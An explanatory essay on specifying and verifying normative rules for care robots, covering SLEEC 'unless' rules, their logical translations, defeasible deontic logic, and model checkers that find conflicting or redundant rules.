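Only the difference in warmth was statistically significant. Students with less power found the partner warmer, which suggests that the roles had some effect. Students in both groups disagreed that the robot was disruptive, and many seem to have ignored it.

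The researchers concluded that the robot's presence did not stop the usual pattern of conflict. Their evidence for this is weak because no group argued without a robot, so they could compare the students only with descriptions of conflict in the mediation literature.

The students' own answers fit the theory less well. On average, they rated their chances to express themselves and be understood between 4 and 5 out of 5 and reported very little emotional conflict, but the raters found weakness or alienation in about half of the same conversations. The students may have answered politely, or the raters may have mistaken ordinary disagreement for trouble. If the raters were wrong, a robot that learned from their labels would interrupt people who were getting on well.

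### When the robot should step in

The researchers used the videos to test software for detecting two of the six states. It looked for withdrawal or aggression in the person with less power, and for inattention or aggression in the person with more power. It used loudness, speed, broken speech and head direction, and reported a problem only when several of these signs agreed.

| | Less power: withdrawn or aggressive | More power: inattentive or aggressive |
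|---|---|---|
| Reports that were right | 42% | 52% |
| Real cases found | 39% | 21% |

Excited students spoke loudly and fast without being hostile, and some sat where the camera could not see their faces well. The signs of trouble also did not always appear at the same time, so requiring several at once made the software miss real cases.

Based on these results, the researchers recommended that the robot start more carefully, with positive interventions that assume nothing about how anyone feels. These first interventions should turn the two people towards each other and encourage them to speak and make decisions. The robot should draw attention to negative emotions only after it has detected a problem several times. Its interventions must also look clearly different from its idle movements, because students had been unsure what the silent robot was for.

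The 2015 robot does almost the opposite. When someone raises their voice, it may first ask if the patient is upset, which already assumes an emotion. A robot that followed the later advice could look from one person to the other and ask if either wanted to add something. This would do little harm if the detection was wrong.

Waiting for several detections makes the robot's intervention more likely to be justified, but delays it. If 42% of detections are right and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of three is right is 1 − 0.58³, or about 80%. The real figure is probably lower, because a student who talks loudly when excited will cause the same error each time. Since the software finds only 39% of real cases, it would take about eight troubled turns on average to detect three. With turns of one to two minutes, each student had only about four to seven turns in the whole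 discussion, so the session might end before the robot intervened. That delay is tolerable when the harm is hurt feelings, but for a safety rule the robot has to intervene on the first detection.

The laboratory later tested a robot that did intervene. According to the abstract in Georgia Tech's *PhD Defense by Michael Pettinati* (2020), Pettinati compared it with the unengaged robot in a series of studies, and the results showed "the potential for robots to make positive differences in human-human communication". The abstract gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear. The first comparison was planned to use the same campus argument, with students who had no facial masking and a partner who followed instructions. Even a good result there would not show whether the robot helps a patient whose caregiver has misread a blank face.

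## Exceptions and conflicting duties

The 2015 rules have no field for exceptions. When a patient walks out of a session, the too-quiet rule soon counts as broken, although nobody expects an absent person to talk. A plain if-then rule applies whenever its condition is true, so a robot that must remind a patient whenever a tablet is due must also remind a patient who is asleep. Logicians call such reasoning monotonic because new facts can add conclusions but cannot remove any.

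An engineer can build exceptions into the condition, as Shim and Arkin did when they excluded "uh-huh" from interruptions. But each exception makes the condition longer, and the rule still doesn't specify what the robot should do instead. In *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025) point out that "when A then B unless C" can also be written "if A and not C then B". They kept "unless" because lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists recommended it and it makes a rule with several exceptions easier to read.

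### The form of a SLEEC rule

The curtain rule for the dressing robot is a SLEEC rule with two exceptions. The general form is:

```
when C0 then O0
unless C1 in which case O1
unless C2 in which case O2
```

C0 is the trigger and O0 is the normal duty. Each defeater is an "unless" clause that cancels the duty before it and puts another in its place. C1 and C2 are the defeaters' conditions, and O1 and O2 are the replacement duties. In the curtain example, C0 is the user's request to open the curtains, C1 is the user being undressed, and C2 is the user being highly distressed. O0 and O2 are to open the curtains, and O1 is to keep them closed and explain why.

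Engineers have built a programming language around this form. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) explains that the language separates events, which happen at an instant, from measures, which the robot can look up at any time. A spoken request is an event, and a heart rate is a measure. The word "within" sets a deadline. The word "otherwise" introduces a fallback, according to *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024).

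For their exercise coach, De Sanctis and colleagues added a scope, such as training time or mealtime, and a rule applies only within its scope. The scope gives an inspector the activation condition missing from the 2015 record. The software joins the scope to the trigger with AND.

### From "unless" to logic

In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, Nicolas Troquard and colleagues translated this form into classical logic, starting with the word "unless" on its own. "Remind the patient unless the patient is asleep" means only "remind the patient if the patient is awake". They rejected the reading that adds "and don't if the patient is asleep", because a speaker can continue with "and if the patient is asleep, it depends on the medicine" without contradiction.

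They therefore defined "φ unless ψ" as ¬ψ → φ, where → means "if... then". On its own, "unless" cancels a duty without forbidding the act, so the robot may still wake the patient. If the night staff want the patient to sleep, they have to add "in which case let the patient sleep". "φ unless ψ in which case χ" means (¬ψ → φ) ∧ (ψ → χ), where ∧ means "and".

Troquard and colleagues then attached each exception to the duty just before it. The general rule becomes three lines:

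- C0 ∧ ¬C1 → O0
- C0 ∧ C1 ∧ ¬C2 → O1
- C0 ∧ C1 ∧ C2 → O2

Whenever the trigger is true, exactly one of these lines applies, so a single rule never produces two competing duties.

Existing reasoning software can work with these lines, but programs differ in how they treat missing facts. Suppose the user asks for the curtains to be open and the camera cannot determine whether the user is dressed. Classical logic treats the missing fact as unknown. If the user is highly distressed, the robot must still open the curtains, because that duty holds whether or not the user is dressed. If the user is calm, neither opening the curtains nor refusing follows from the rule. Troquard and colleagues also wrote the rule in Prolog, a logic programming language that treats a missing fact as false. A robot running that version would treat the calm user as undressed and keep the curtains closed.

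This default protects privacy here, but it would be dangerous for a statement such as "the patient is in pain". Engineers who use Prolog should word each statement so that a missing value leads to the safer response.

Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, argued that this definition of "unless", which is equivalent to an inclusive "or", leads to inconsistencies when a rule has several exceptions. They replaced it with a chain of tests: if the user is dressed, open the curtains; otherwise, if the user is not highly distressed, keep them closed; otherwise, open them. When the user has asked, this chain always gives the same result as the three lines above, so the objection does not affect the full form with "in which case".

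Their version also omits the user's request and the robot's explanation. Without the request, a robot that followed the rule literally would open the curtains for anyone who was dressed. Their general template has a more serious problem, because it tests the exceptions only if the trigger is false. They avoided this in the curtain rule by starting from "dressed" instead of the request. If an engineer copied another SLEEC rule into the template unchanged, its exceptions would never apply when they should.

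### How hard the reasoning can get

Troquard and colleagues proved that deciding whether a duty follows from a set of SLEEC rules is coNP-complete. A single situation in which all the rules hold and the duty does not is enough to show that the duty does not follow, and a computer can check such a situation quickly. Showing that the duty does follow requires ruling out every such situation, and nobody knows a method that always does this quickly. The number of possible situations doubles with each added true-or-false statement, from about a million for twenty statements to about a trillion for forty.

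Their proof uses very simple rules. The statement "x or y or z" can be written as a SLEEC rule: if x is false then z, unless y. A collection of such statements is an instance of 3SAT, a standard hard problem in computer science, so reasoning about SLEEC rules must be at least as hard. They also found that when every condition is a negated statement and every duty is an unnegated one, the time needed grows only polynomially with the size of the rules.

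A working robot should rarely meet the hard case, which matters more to designers who want to know what their rules imply in every possible situation. If the robot has a value for every condition and each duty is a plain list of actions, it only has to find the line that applies. The formulas also stay manageable, although their size grows with the square of the number of exceptions because each line repeats the earlier conditions. Three exceptions give 13 mentions of a condition, and ten give 76.

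### The exercise-coaching rule

The rule that De Sanctis and colleagues used as their main example has three exceptions:

```
SCOPE   training time
IF      the patient is not exercising
THEN    show the next exercise after 1 minute
UNLESS  the patient did too few repetitions
        IN WHICH CASE encourage the patient
UNLESS  the robot has already encouraged the patient
        IN WHICH CASE ask the patient on the screen
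UNLESS  the exercises have caused physical problems
        IN WHICH CASE announce that the session is suspended
                      AND alert the nurse
```

Suppose a patient stops after six of ten squats. The robot encourages them to finish. If they still don't continue, it asks how they are and offers a longer rest or some water. If the squats have hurt their knee, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

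The rule is less clear about a patient whose knee hurts before the robot has given any encouragement. On one reading, the robot considers all three exceptions and follows the last one that is true. On the other, each exception depends on the one before, so the robot considers the knee only if the patient did too few repetitions and has already had encouragement. The table gives the outcome for every combination when the patient has stopped exercising.

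| Too few repetitions | Already encouraged | In difficulty | Last true exception wins | Each exception depends on the one before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Next exercise | Next exercise |
| Yes | No | No | Encourage | Encourage |
| No | Yes | No | Ask | Next exercise |
| Yes | Yes | No | Ask | Ask |
| No | No | Yes | Suspend, alert nurse | Next exercise |
| Yes | No | Yes | Suspend, alert nurse | Encourage |
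| No | Yes | Yes | Suspend, alert nurse | Next exercise |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Suspend, alert nurse | Suspend, alert nurse |

The readings give different results in half of the rows. If each exception depends on the one before, the robot urges a patient with a painful knee to do the remaining four squats. A patient who feels the pain after completing all ten is worse off, because the robot shows the next exercise a minute later.

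De Sanctis and colleagues write that the last clause takes priority over the others, which suggests that the last true exception wins. But their formula and program both follow Troquard and colleagues' translation, in which each exception depends on the one before. They defend this result, arguing that checking for physical problems only after encouragement prevents needless interruptions and helps the robot distinguish low motivation from real problems.

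This defence is weak. The condition is met only when the patient has physical problems, and the robot then has no need to test the patient's motivation. Leaving severe problems to the robot's mission logic, as the paper proposes, also does not help a patient with a sore knee, which is not an emergency but is a good reason to stop doing squats.

Moving the exception about physical problems to the top would not help, because the exceptions after it could then override it. The exception should instead be a separate rule, with "and has no physical problems" added to the trigger of the coaching rule so that the two cannot conflict. The separate rule would also apply to a patient who carries on despite the pain, whom the original rule does not cover because it is triggered only when the patient has stopped.

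### One convention does not suit every rule

Applying the last exception whose condition is true would not fix all of the coach's rules. In the third row of the table, the patient has finished the exercise after some encouragement, and the robot asks how to go on, although it could simply show the next exercise. The mealtime rule is a clearer case. By default, the robot delivers the planned meal. If the patient wants something outside the diet, the robot explains the diet and still delivers the planned meal. But if the patient is particularly distressed, it brings a different meal that the diet allows. If the last true exception applied, a distressed patient who was happy with the planned meal would get a different one, so each exception here should depend on the one before.

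The rule for a patient who is not ready to eat needs both conventions. The robot reminds the patient, with three exceptions:

- If the patient is asleep, it wakes them gently within five minutes and otherwise alerts a nurse.
- If the patient is in REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams, it lets them sleep and informs a nurse.
- If the patient is at risk of hypoglycaemia, dangerously low blood sugar, it alerts a nurse.

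REM sleep is a kind of sleep, so the exception for REM sleep naturally depends on the exception for sleep. The risk of low blood sugar has nothing to do with REM sleep, but in De Sanctis and colleagues' translation, the robot raises the hypoglycaemia alert only for a patient in REM sleep. A patient who is awake and at risk gets a reminder to eat. The language would be better if it let rule writers mark whether an exception refines the previous one or stands alone.

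The curtain rule cannot expose this problem, because the two readings can differ only when the user is both dressed and highly distressed, and in that case both have the robot open the curtains. In a footnote, Troquard and colleagues mention another way to bracket the rule and say that a similar analysis applies. Applying their definitions to that bracketing gives the reading in which the last true exception takes precedence, so whether the patient with the painful knee gets a nurse depends on where the brackets go.

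Long chains of "unless" are also hard to proofread. In another of the coach's rules, a patient wants the door closed for privacy when the room is too warm. The robot should ask permission to keep the door open, "unless permission was not asked", in which case it does nothing. Under either reading, the rule taken literally means that a robot that has not asked will never ask. The word "not" is probably a mistake, but it remained after review by four experts.

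### Duties that arise from a breach

A robot that follows an exception has done nothing wrong, because the exception cancelled its original duty. But when a robot breaks a duty that still holds, it may acquire a new one, which philosophers call a contrary-to-duty obligation. Suppose the robot must offer a patient a tablet at eight o'clock. It has done its duty even if the patient declines the tablet. If the dispenser jams and the robot offers nothing, it has broken that duty and should now tell a nurse.

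An engineer could treat a jammed dispenser as an exception by writing the rule "offer the tablet unless the dispenser is jammed; if it is, tell the nurse". The robot would still tell the nurse, but it would not log the missed dose as a breach. A care home that wants to know how many doses its robots have missed should therefore distinguish exceptions from breaches.

Standard deontic logic handles such duties badly, as the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963. Let p mean that the robot offers the tablet and q that it reports a missed dose. Four statements seem true together:

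1. The robot ought to offer the tablet: O p.
2. It ought to be that if the robot offers the tablet, it does not report a missed dose: O(p → ¬q).
3. If the robot does not offer the tablet, it ought to report a missed dose: ¬p → O q.
4. The robot did not offer the tablet: ¬p.

In every acceptable world, the robot offers the tablet and therefore makes no report, so statements 1 and 2 imply O ¬q (the robot must not report). Statements 3 and 4 imply O q (it must report). The standard system rules out conflicting duties, so the four statements are inconsistent, although each is sensible.

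Rewriting statement 3 as O(¬p → q) removes the contradiction but makes the statement useless. The robot offers the tablet in every acceptable world, so any statement that begins "if it does not offer the tablet" is true there. By the same reasoning, it ought to be that if the robot does not offer the tablet, it plays the trumpet. The robot also could no longer conclude that it should call the nurse now. Nothing has gone wrong in the acceptable worlds, so the robot cannot use them to work out what to do after a failure.

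### Defeasible deontic logic

Defeasible deontic logic was designed for legal reasoning, in which rules have exceptions and people break them. A conclusion is defeasible if a stronger rule can defeat it. Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, used it to control a simulated robot arm. It has these parts:

- *Facts* are statements that the software takes as true.
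- *Rules* lead from conditions to a conclusion. The conclusion of a strict rule (→) always follows. The conclusion of a defeasible rule (⇒) follows unless a stronger conflicting rule applies. The sign ⇒O marks a defeasible rule whose conclusion is an obligation.
- A *superiority relation* determines which rule prevails in a conflict. For example, r2 > r1 means that r2 defeats r1.
- A *chain of fallback duties*, written b1 ⊗ b2 ⊗ b3, can be the conclusion of a rule. At first b1 is obligatory. If the facts show that b1 did not happen, b2 becomes obligatory, and after that b3.

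The missed dose needs two rules:

```
r1:  tablet_scheduled  ⇒O  offer_tablet ⊗ tell_nurse ⊗ sound_alarm
r2:  doctor_cancelled  ⇒O  ¬offer_tablet
r2 > r1
```

| Facts | The robot's current duty |
|---|---|
| The tablet is on the schedule | Offer the tablet |
| The tablet is on the schedule; the robot has not offered it | Tell the nurse |
| As above, and the robot has not told the nurse | Sound the alarm |
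| The tablet is on the schedule; the doctor has cancelled it | Do not offer the tablet |

The duty to tell the nurse applies only after a breach, so it never conflicts with a duty to stay silent on mornings without one. If the doctor cancels the tablet, r2 defeats the duty to offer it. The robot can then withhold the tablet without breaching a duty, so it sends no false report.

The notation cannot represent time, however. At one second past eight, the robot has not yet offered the tablet, but it is too early to say it has missed the dose, so another program must decide when to count the tablet as not offered. A SLEEC rule can include the deadline: when the tablet is due, offer it within 15 minutes, otherwise tell the nurse. But De Sanctis and colleagues' version of the syntax allows only one fallback action after a deadline. If the message to the nurse failed to send, their robot would have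 no further duty, whereas the chain above still leads to the alarm.

Waldner and colleagues had a robot arm push a cube across a grid of nine squares. One rule banned the cube from the centre square and required the arm to move it out if it got in. A green sign permitted entry, and this permission outranked the ban. Over 400 runs, the arm that followed the rules kept the cube out of forbidden squares 64.7% of the time, 5.9 times as often as an arm that ignored them. Adding a margin for errors in perception raised the figure to 88.7%.

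These figures come from a simulation with a cube, so they don't indicate how often a care robot would keep its rules. They do show why fallback duties matter, because even a robot that reasons correctly will break rules when it misjudges where things are. In another test, the researchers added a rule partway through a run. This put the arm in breach even though it had made no error, and a fallback duty let it recover. A care robot could face the same situation when a doctor changes a prescription at short notice.

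### Conflicts between rules and conflicts between values

Two rules conflict logically if no conduct can satisfy both. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* defines an extreme case, in which triggering one rule inevitably violates another. This would happen in a care home if the robot had to tell the family whenever a patient refused a tablet but was forbidden to discuss medicines with them, because every refusal would lead to a breach.

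Software can find such conflicts before anyone uses the robot if an engineer has specified which acts exclude each other. In Troquard and colleagues' curtain formula, the duty to open and the duty not to open are separate statements, so both could be true without the software detecting a contradiction. To catch such conflicts, De Sanctis and colleagues added an explicit condition that their robot must never be required to open and close the door at the same time.

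Values can conflict even when the rules are consistent. Townsend and colleagues define a conflict of values as a case in which only one value can prevail and the other must be sacrificed. For example, the curtain rule gives the robot exactly one duty in every situation, but a calm, undressed user who wants the curtains open still loses some autonomy.

Their own example is a care robot whose user refuses medicine. Respect for autonomy favours accepting the refusal, while preventing harm favours giving the medicine. They mapped the choice on a decision ladder, a diagram that psychologists use to break a decision into steps. The steps lead up from noticing a signal to choosing a goal, then down to carrying out the action. The robot can notice that medicine is due and carry out the response, but people such as doctors, nurses, carers and patients choose in advance which goal has priority. This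 gave four rules:

| Medicine | Situation | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Critical, such as an asthma inhaler | High urgency | Gives the medicine and calls for support immediately |
| Critical, such as an antibiotic | Moderate or low urgency | Waits two hours, then gives the medicine and calls for support |
| Not critical, such as a vitamin | Fewer than ten refusals in a row | Does not give it, and counts the refusal |
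| Not critical | Ten refusals in a row | Calls for support and resets the count |

The formal version of the two rules on critical medicine differs from the English in two places. Its exception applies only if the urgency is below medium, so a medicine of medium urgency falls under the one-minute deadline for urgent cases. It also changes "waits two hours" to "within two hours". If a user refuses a low-urgency antibiotic at nine, a nurse who approved the English rule would expect the robot to wait until at least eleven, but the formal rule requires the robot to give the medicine by eleven.

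The more serious problem is that the conditions cover how critical and urgent the medicine is, but not whether the user understands the consequences of refusing. The robot therefore treats an adult who has thought carefully about refusing a critical medicine the same as one who is confused. It is also unclear how a robot could, without using force, give medicine to someone who refuses it. A better rule for critical medicine would oblige the robot to call for support immediately and forbid it from giving the medicine itself while the user refuses.

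Townsend and colleagues do not claim that the choice is morally right. They left stakeholder interviews to future work, so the priorities in the table illustrate a method and do not come from nurses or patients.

### What an order of exceptions settles and hides

Once people agree on an order and how to read it, the robot's duty is fixed for every combination of conditions. An inspector can list the outcomes in a table, as with the painful knee, and ask a clinician about each row. The expert-set priority in the 2015 governor is more limited because it ranks only the robot's responses.

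A ranking of values does not record why one value prevailed or how close the decision was. Townsend and colleagues acknowledge that even "prevent harm before respecting autonomy" cannot hold in every case, because the harm may be trivial and the loss of autonomy grave. They draw on the philosopher Shelly Kagan, who argued that moral considerations do not simply add up, since the weight of one can depend on which others are present. If so, a ranking that is right for an inhaler may be wrong for a sleeping pill, and an engineer cannot tell this from the ranking alone.

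De Sanctis and colleagues restored some of this information by labelling each clause with the principles it serves or sets back. In the exercise-coaching rule, asking the patient how to go on serves autonomy and dignity but sets back the benefit of exercise. Suspending the session serves dignity and the avoidance of harm but also sets back the benefit of exercise.

Labels can hide disagreement too. Another of the coach's rules stops the robot from sharing a patient's data without consent. Two of the four experts thought this protected the patient's autonomy, but a third considered it a legal requirement that did nothing to promote autonomy. The researchers sided with the third, and the final label lists privacy and explanation but not autonomy. The dispute appears in the published interviews, which a therapist is unlikely to read. A short note beside the clause, with the objection and the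 reason for overruling it, would help whoever has to revise the rule.

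## Checking a rule set before the robot is used

Four experts reviewed the exercise coach's rules but missed a mistaken "not" that would probably stop the robot from ever asking to keep the door open. People easily miss such faults because a rule that looks sensible alone can still go wrong when combined with other rules or with the robot's design. Software can search these combinations for faults before the robot is used with patients.

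### What software can check

| Fault | Care example |
|---|---|
| Two rules demand incompatible acts | The robot must announce each tablet aloud within five minutes, but it must not speak while the patient is asleep. A tablet falls due during a nap. |
| One rule makes another redundant | "When a tablet is due, remind the patient within ten minutes" already covers "when a tablet is due, remind the patient within thirty minutes". |
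| A rule can never fire | A rule applies only when the patient is alone and a nurse is in the room. |
| A case is missing | The rules cover a patient who takes a tablet and one who refuses it, but not one who drops it. |
| The robot's design breaks a rule | The robot must call a nurse within a minute of a fall, but its program finishes the current task before it checks for falls. |

Missing cases are the hardest to find automatically. Software can detect that no rule applies to a dropped tablet, but a person has to decide whether one should.

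### The two hospital robots

In *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014) used a theorem prover, a program that searches for logical proofs, to compare four ethical codes for a hospital with two robots. One robot can end a patient's life support and the other can delay pain medication. They adapted the example from a 2006 paper by Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello.

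Here, t means that robot 1 ends life support, and d means that robot 2 delays the medication. Furbach and colleagues write obligation as □, which avoids confusion with the code called `O`.

| Code | Formulas | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `J` | `J → □t` | Robot 1 must end life support |
| `J*` | `J* → J` and `J* → □d` | `J` applies, and robot 2 must delay the medication |
| `O` | `O → □¬d` | Robot 2 must not delay the medication |
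| `O*` | `O* → O` and `O* → □¬t` | `O` applies, and robot 1 must not end life support |

Four more formulas rate the outcomes from `(-!!)`, the worst, to `(+!!)`, the best:

| | Medication delayed | Medication on time |
|---|---|---|
| Life support ended | `t ∧ d → (-!!)` | `t ∧ ¬d → (-!)` |
| Life support continued | `¬t ∧ d → (-)` | `¬t ∧ ¬d → (+!!)` |

Furbach and colleagues also specify that these ratings hold in every acceptable world, meaning every world in which all obligations are kept. To test whether `O*` guarantees the best outcome, they assume the opposite and look for a contradiction. The assumption is `O* ∧ ◇¬(+!!)`, where ◇ means "it is permitted that". In other words, `O*` is in force and some acceptable world lacks the best outcome. The contradiction follows in four steps:

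1. `O*` implies `O`, so robot 2 delivers the medication on time in every acceptable world.
2. `O*` also implies `□¬t`, so robot 1 continues life support in every acceptable world.
3. Every acceptable world therefore satisfies `¬t ∧ ¬d` and has the best outcome.
4. This contradicts the assumption that one of them lacks it.

The prover took about 0.05 seconds to do this, or 2.6 seconds including the translation into its own input format. The same test fails for the other three codes. `O`, for example, leaves robot 1 free to end life support. `J*` obliges the robots to bring about the worst outcome, but it is consistent, so a consistency check alone would not rule it out.

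The proof for `O*` rests on several assumptions:

- *The robots keep the code.* Furbach and colleagues conclude that the best outcome "will come to pass" under `O*`. Strictly, they proved that it ought to. A faulty robot can still end life support, because `¬t` does not follow from `□¬t`.
- *The ratings are right.* The formulas treat ending life support as harmful even if the patient has refused further treatment. They also treat every delay of pain medication as harmful, including one that prevents an overdose.
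- *Nothing else affects the outcome.* There is no formula for a nurse who delays the medication or for a power cut.
- *The norms are consistent.* If `J` and `O*` were both in force, robot 1 would have to end life support and also continue it. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the prover would "prove" the best outcome, and the worst one too. An engineer should therefore test the norms for consistency before asking what they guarantee.

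The prover can also find redundant norms. The engineer replaces a norm with its negation. If the prover then finds a contradiction, the remaining norms already imply the original one.

Furbach and colleagues applied these tests to a variant of Chisholm's puzzle, about a man who ought not to steal but does. They used the prover to confirm that the usual formalisation is inconsistent. In another, the statements are consistent, but "if he does not steal, he ought not to be punished" is redundant, because he does steal and an if-then statement with a false condition is automatically true.

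Testing a care robot's rules for redundancy could give a misleading result if the test includes the facts of a particular day. If those facts include that the robot did not offer a tablet this morning, the rule for mornings when it does offer one will appear redundant. Deleting that rule would leave a gap if the robot offers the tablet the next day. Engineers should leave such facts out of the test.

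### Rules with time limits

The hospital formulas have no clock, so they cannot specify how many minutes count as a delay. Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, presented a framework for SLEEC rules with time limits in the Journal of Systems and Software. It has three stages:

1. Experts such as lawyers and ethicists write the rules, and software translates them into a timed process model.
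2. A model checker, a program that explores every possible behaviour of a model, looks for conflicts and redundancies. The experts then revise the rules.
3. The model checker compares a model of the robot's software with the rules.

In this language, a prohibition must have a time limit, because one without it would disable the action permanently. A time limit suits "do not ask again for ten minutes" but not "never tell visitors what the tablet is for". An engineer would have to restart the second prohibition at each visit and guess how long the visit will last. The experts who tried the language named this requirement as its main constraint.

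The translation uses tock-CSP, a notation for processes that specifies which events can happen and in what order. A special event called *tock* marks the passing of one second. For example, the rule "when a tablet is due and the patient is awake, remind the patient within two minutes" becomes a process with four steps:

1. Wait for the event "tablet due".
2. Check at once whether the patient is awake. If not, return to step 1.
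3. Allow at most 120 tocks before the reminder.
4. After the reminder, return to step 1.

The meaning of the rule is the set of event sequences that this process allows. A sequence with a 121st tock before the reminder is not in the set.

If a rule has several "unless" clauses, this translation applies the last one whose condition is true. The exercise coach would therefore always alert a nurse to a painful knee, which it does not always do under Troquard and colleagues' translation. Clinicians who approve a rule need to know which translation the robot's engineers will use.

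To find conflicts, the checker runs two rules side by side. They share the same readings, such as whether the patient is awake, and an event that both rules mention can happen only if both allow it. The rules conflict if they can reach a point where nothing can happen, or where only time can pass. Suppose a care robot has these two rules:

- When the battery is critical, return to the charger within one minute.
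- After sounding the patient's alarm, do not return to the charger for five minutes.

| Time | Event | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The battery becomes critical | Return by 60 s |
| 13 s | The robot sounds the alarm | Do not return before 313 s |
| 60 s | The deadline arrives | The robot must return and must not return |

This conflict is a care version of one that Yaman and colleagues found between two rules for a firefighting drone, and it uses the same timings. Someone testing the robot by hand could easily miss it, because it occurs only when the two events happen close together. The checker produces the sequence of events as a counterexample.

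A rule is redundant if it allows every sequence that another rule allows. For example, a rule requiring a reminder within thirty minutes is redundant if another requires one within ten. The checker compares rules in pairs, so it can miss a rule that is redundant only because of two others combined. "Remind the patient when a tablet is due" adds nothing if one rule requires the reminder for patients who are awake and another requires it for patients who are asleep, but neither rule alone makes it redundant. This kind of redundancy is harmless, apart from the extra rule to maintain.

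In the last stage, engineers draw the robot's software in RoboChart, a notation for diagrams of states and the transitions between them. Software translates this diagram into tock-CSP too, and the checker looks for a sequence that the robot model can produce but the rule does not allow.

### The dressing robot

Yaman and colleagues tested the framework on the drone and on a robot that helps a physically impaired person put on a gown or coat at home. The dressing robot also monitors its user for falls with a smartwatch and cameras, and it can call a support service.

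Five experts in fields such as law, ethics and psychology wrote 14 rules for the dressing robot. The researchers added seven more to cover other features of the language.

| | Dressing robot | Firefighting drone |
|---|---|---|
| Rules at the start | 21 | 17 |
| Conflicts found | 3 | 8 |
| Redundancies found | 6 | 22 |
| Rules after revision | 16 | 9 |
| Rules checked against the design | 5 | 2 |
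| Rules the design broke | 1 | 1 |

The experts agreed that all the conflicts and redundancies were real. However, the dressing robot's conflicts arose because experts had written the same rule with different names for the robot's capabilities. These conflicts therefore don't show how well the check finds duties that truly clash.

The researchers checked the design against only five of the 16 rules, and it passed four. They left out rules that involved capabilities the design lacked. One of these obliges the robot to refer the user to a human carer when it lacks the information the user wants. A robot that cannot make referrals will break this rule whenever it applies, so a care home should treat an unchecked rule as an open problem.

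The rule that the design broke concerns abandoned dressing. The robot has two minutes to agree with the user on another attempt. If they do not agree in that time, it must call support, provided that the user assents. The design also had a separate requirement to complete a call for support within one minute of a fall. The checker found this sequence:

1. The user falls.
2. Dressing starts.
3. The user assents to a call for support, and the robot begins to make it.
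4. Dressing is abandoned.

The robot now has to complete the call within a minute, but the retry rule blocks the call for two minutes. The checker covers every case the model permits, however unlikely, and in this counterexample dressing starts after the fall and the room is at −2 °C. But a user could easily fall while being dressed, and the rules would conflict in the same way.

A domain expert decided that the one-minute deadline was too strict, so the repair was to relax it. This seems wrong because a person who has fallen might wait longer for help just because the dressing failed. An earlier version of the article, *Specification, Validation and Verification of Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Requirements* (Yaman, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2023), described a better repair. It treats a call about a fall and a call about dressing as different events, so the retry rule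 delays only the call about dressing.

The fall rule also differs between the two versions. In 2023 it had no deadline, and the researchers gave this as the reason it did not conflict with the retry rule. The 2025 article prints the rule with a one-minute deadline but still reports no conflict. By the researchers' own reasoning, the printed rules do conflict. Someone may have added the deadline after the check. An inspector should therefore ask for the exact file that the software checked, because a table in a report may differ from it.

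Only 49 of the 210 possible pairs of rules had events in common and needed checking. On a powerful server, this took up to 38 minutes in total. Checking the design against four of the rules took another 14 minutes. These times are acceptable for work done before the robot is used, but longer deadlines made the checks much slower:

| Deadlines | Time to check the rules for conflicts and redundancies |
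|---|---|
| As the experts wrote them | Up to 38 minutes |
| Twice as long | Up to 92 minutes |
| Four times as long | Up to 5.3 hours |
| Eight times as long | Redundancy check unfinished after 6 hours |

The model advances one second at a time, and readings such as the room temperature can change at every step. Medication rules often cover hours or days, and a 24-hour limit takes 86,400 steps. The researchers suggested using the largest step that divides both rules' time limits exactly, but had not implemented this. With limits of 24 hours and 8 hours, each step could be 8 hours long and the model would need only three. It would still need 2,880 steps if the limits were 24 hours and 30 seconds.

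### Helping people repair the rules

The experts found the checks useful but wanted clearer explanations of what caused each conflict. Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025), in *LEGOS-SLEEC*, presented a tool for people without formal training. It translates SLEEC rules into first-order logic and searches for a situation that shows a fault. It has five checks:

- Can two rules conflict in some situation?
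- Does a rule lead to a conflict every time it applies?
- Is a rule redundant, given all the others?
- Do the rules prevent something desirable?
- Do the rules allow something undesirable?

The last two go beyond the 2025 framework, but people must first describe the desirable or undesirable behaviour. So the tool can find a missing case only if somebody has thought of the harm that case could cause.

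One of the tool's examples is a home robot that finds a person on the floor. If the person does not assent, the robot must not call the emergency services for ten minutes. If the smoke alarm goes off, it must call them within five minutes. The rules conflict when the person refuses help and the alarm sounds. As with the dressing robot, the rules use one event name for two different calls. Someone who refuses an ambulance has not refused the fire brigade, so making the calls separate events would resolve the conflict without weakening either rule.

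The same rules also permit an undesirable behaviour, in which the smoke alarm sounds, the user does not turn it off and the robot makes no call within a minute. The robot breaks no rule, because the smoke rule allows it five minutes. The tool displays such a situation and lists the rules that mention the same events. A person can then shorten the deadline or write a new rule.

Eight people, including a lawyer, a doctor and an ethicist, used an earlier version of the tool. They wrote 233 rules, and the tool found 40 faults in them. They complained that it did not catch typing errors and that its reports included every reading at every moment, most of them irrelevant. The new version checks the text as people type and shows only the readings relevant to the fault.

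Four people then compared the versions, each using the old one for two rule sets and the new one for two others. The table gives the time each person took to understand and resolve a fault, presumably in minutes.

| | Conflict, old version | Conflict, new version | Gap, old version | Gap, new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologist | 6.27 | 2.49 | 6.46 | 2.45 |
| Doctor | 1.50 | 1.15 | 3.30 | 1.29 |
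| Software engineer | 3.51 | 2.42 | 5.82 | 2.69 |
| Philosopher | 3.39 | 2.36 | 4.26 | 3.10 |

Everyone was faster with the new version, but this is weak evidence because each person's old and new tasks used different rules. On the one conflict from elderly care, the doctor who used the old version was faster than both people who used the new one. The list of related rules helped when it was short, but Kolyakov and colleagues found it less useful once it had more than four rules. They measured speed but did not report whether the repairs were good, which matters because a quick repair to the smoke example could leave someone in a burning house.

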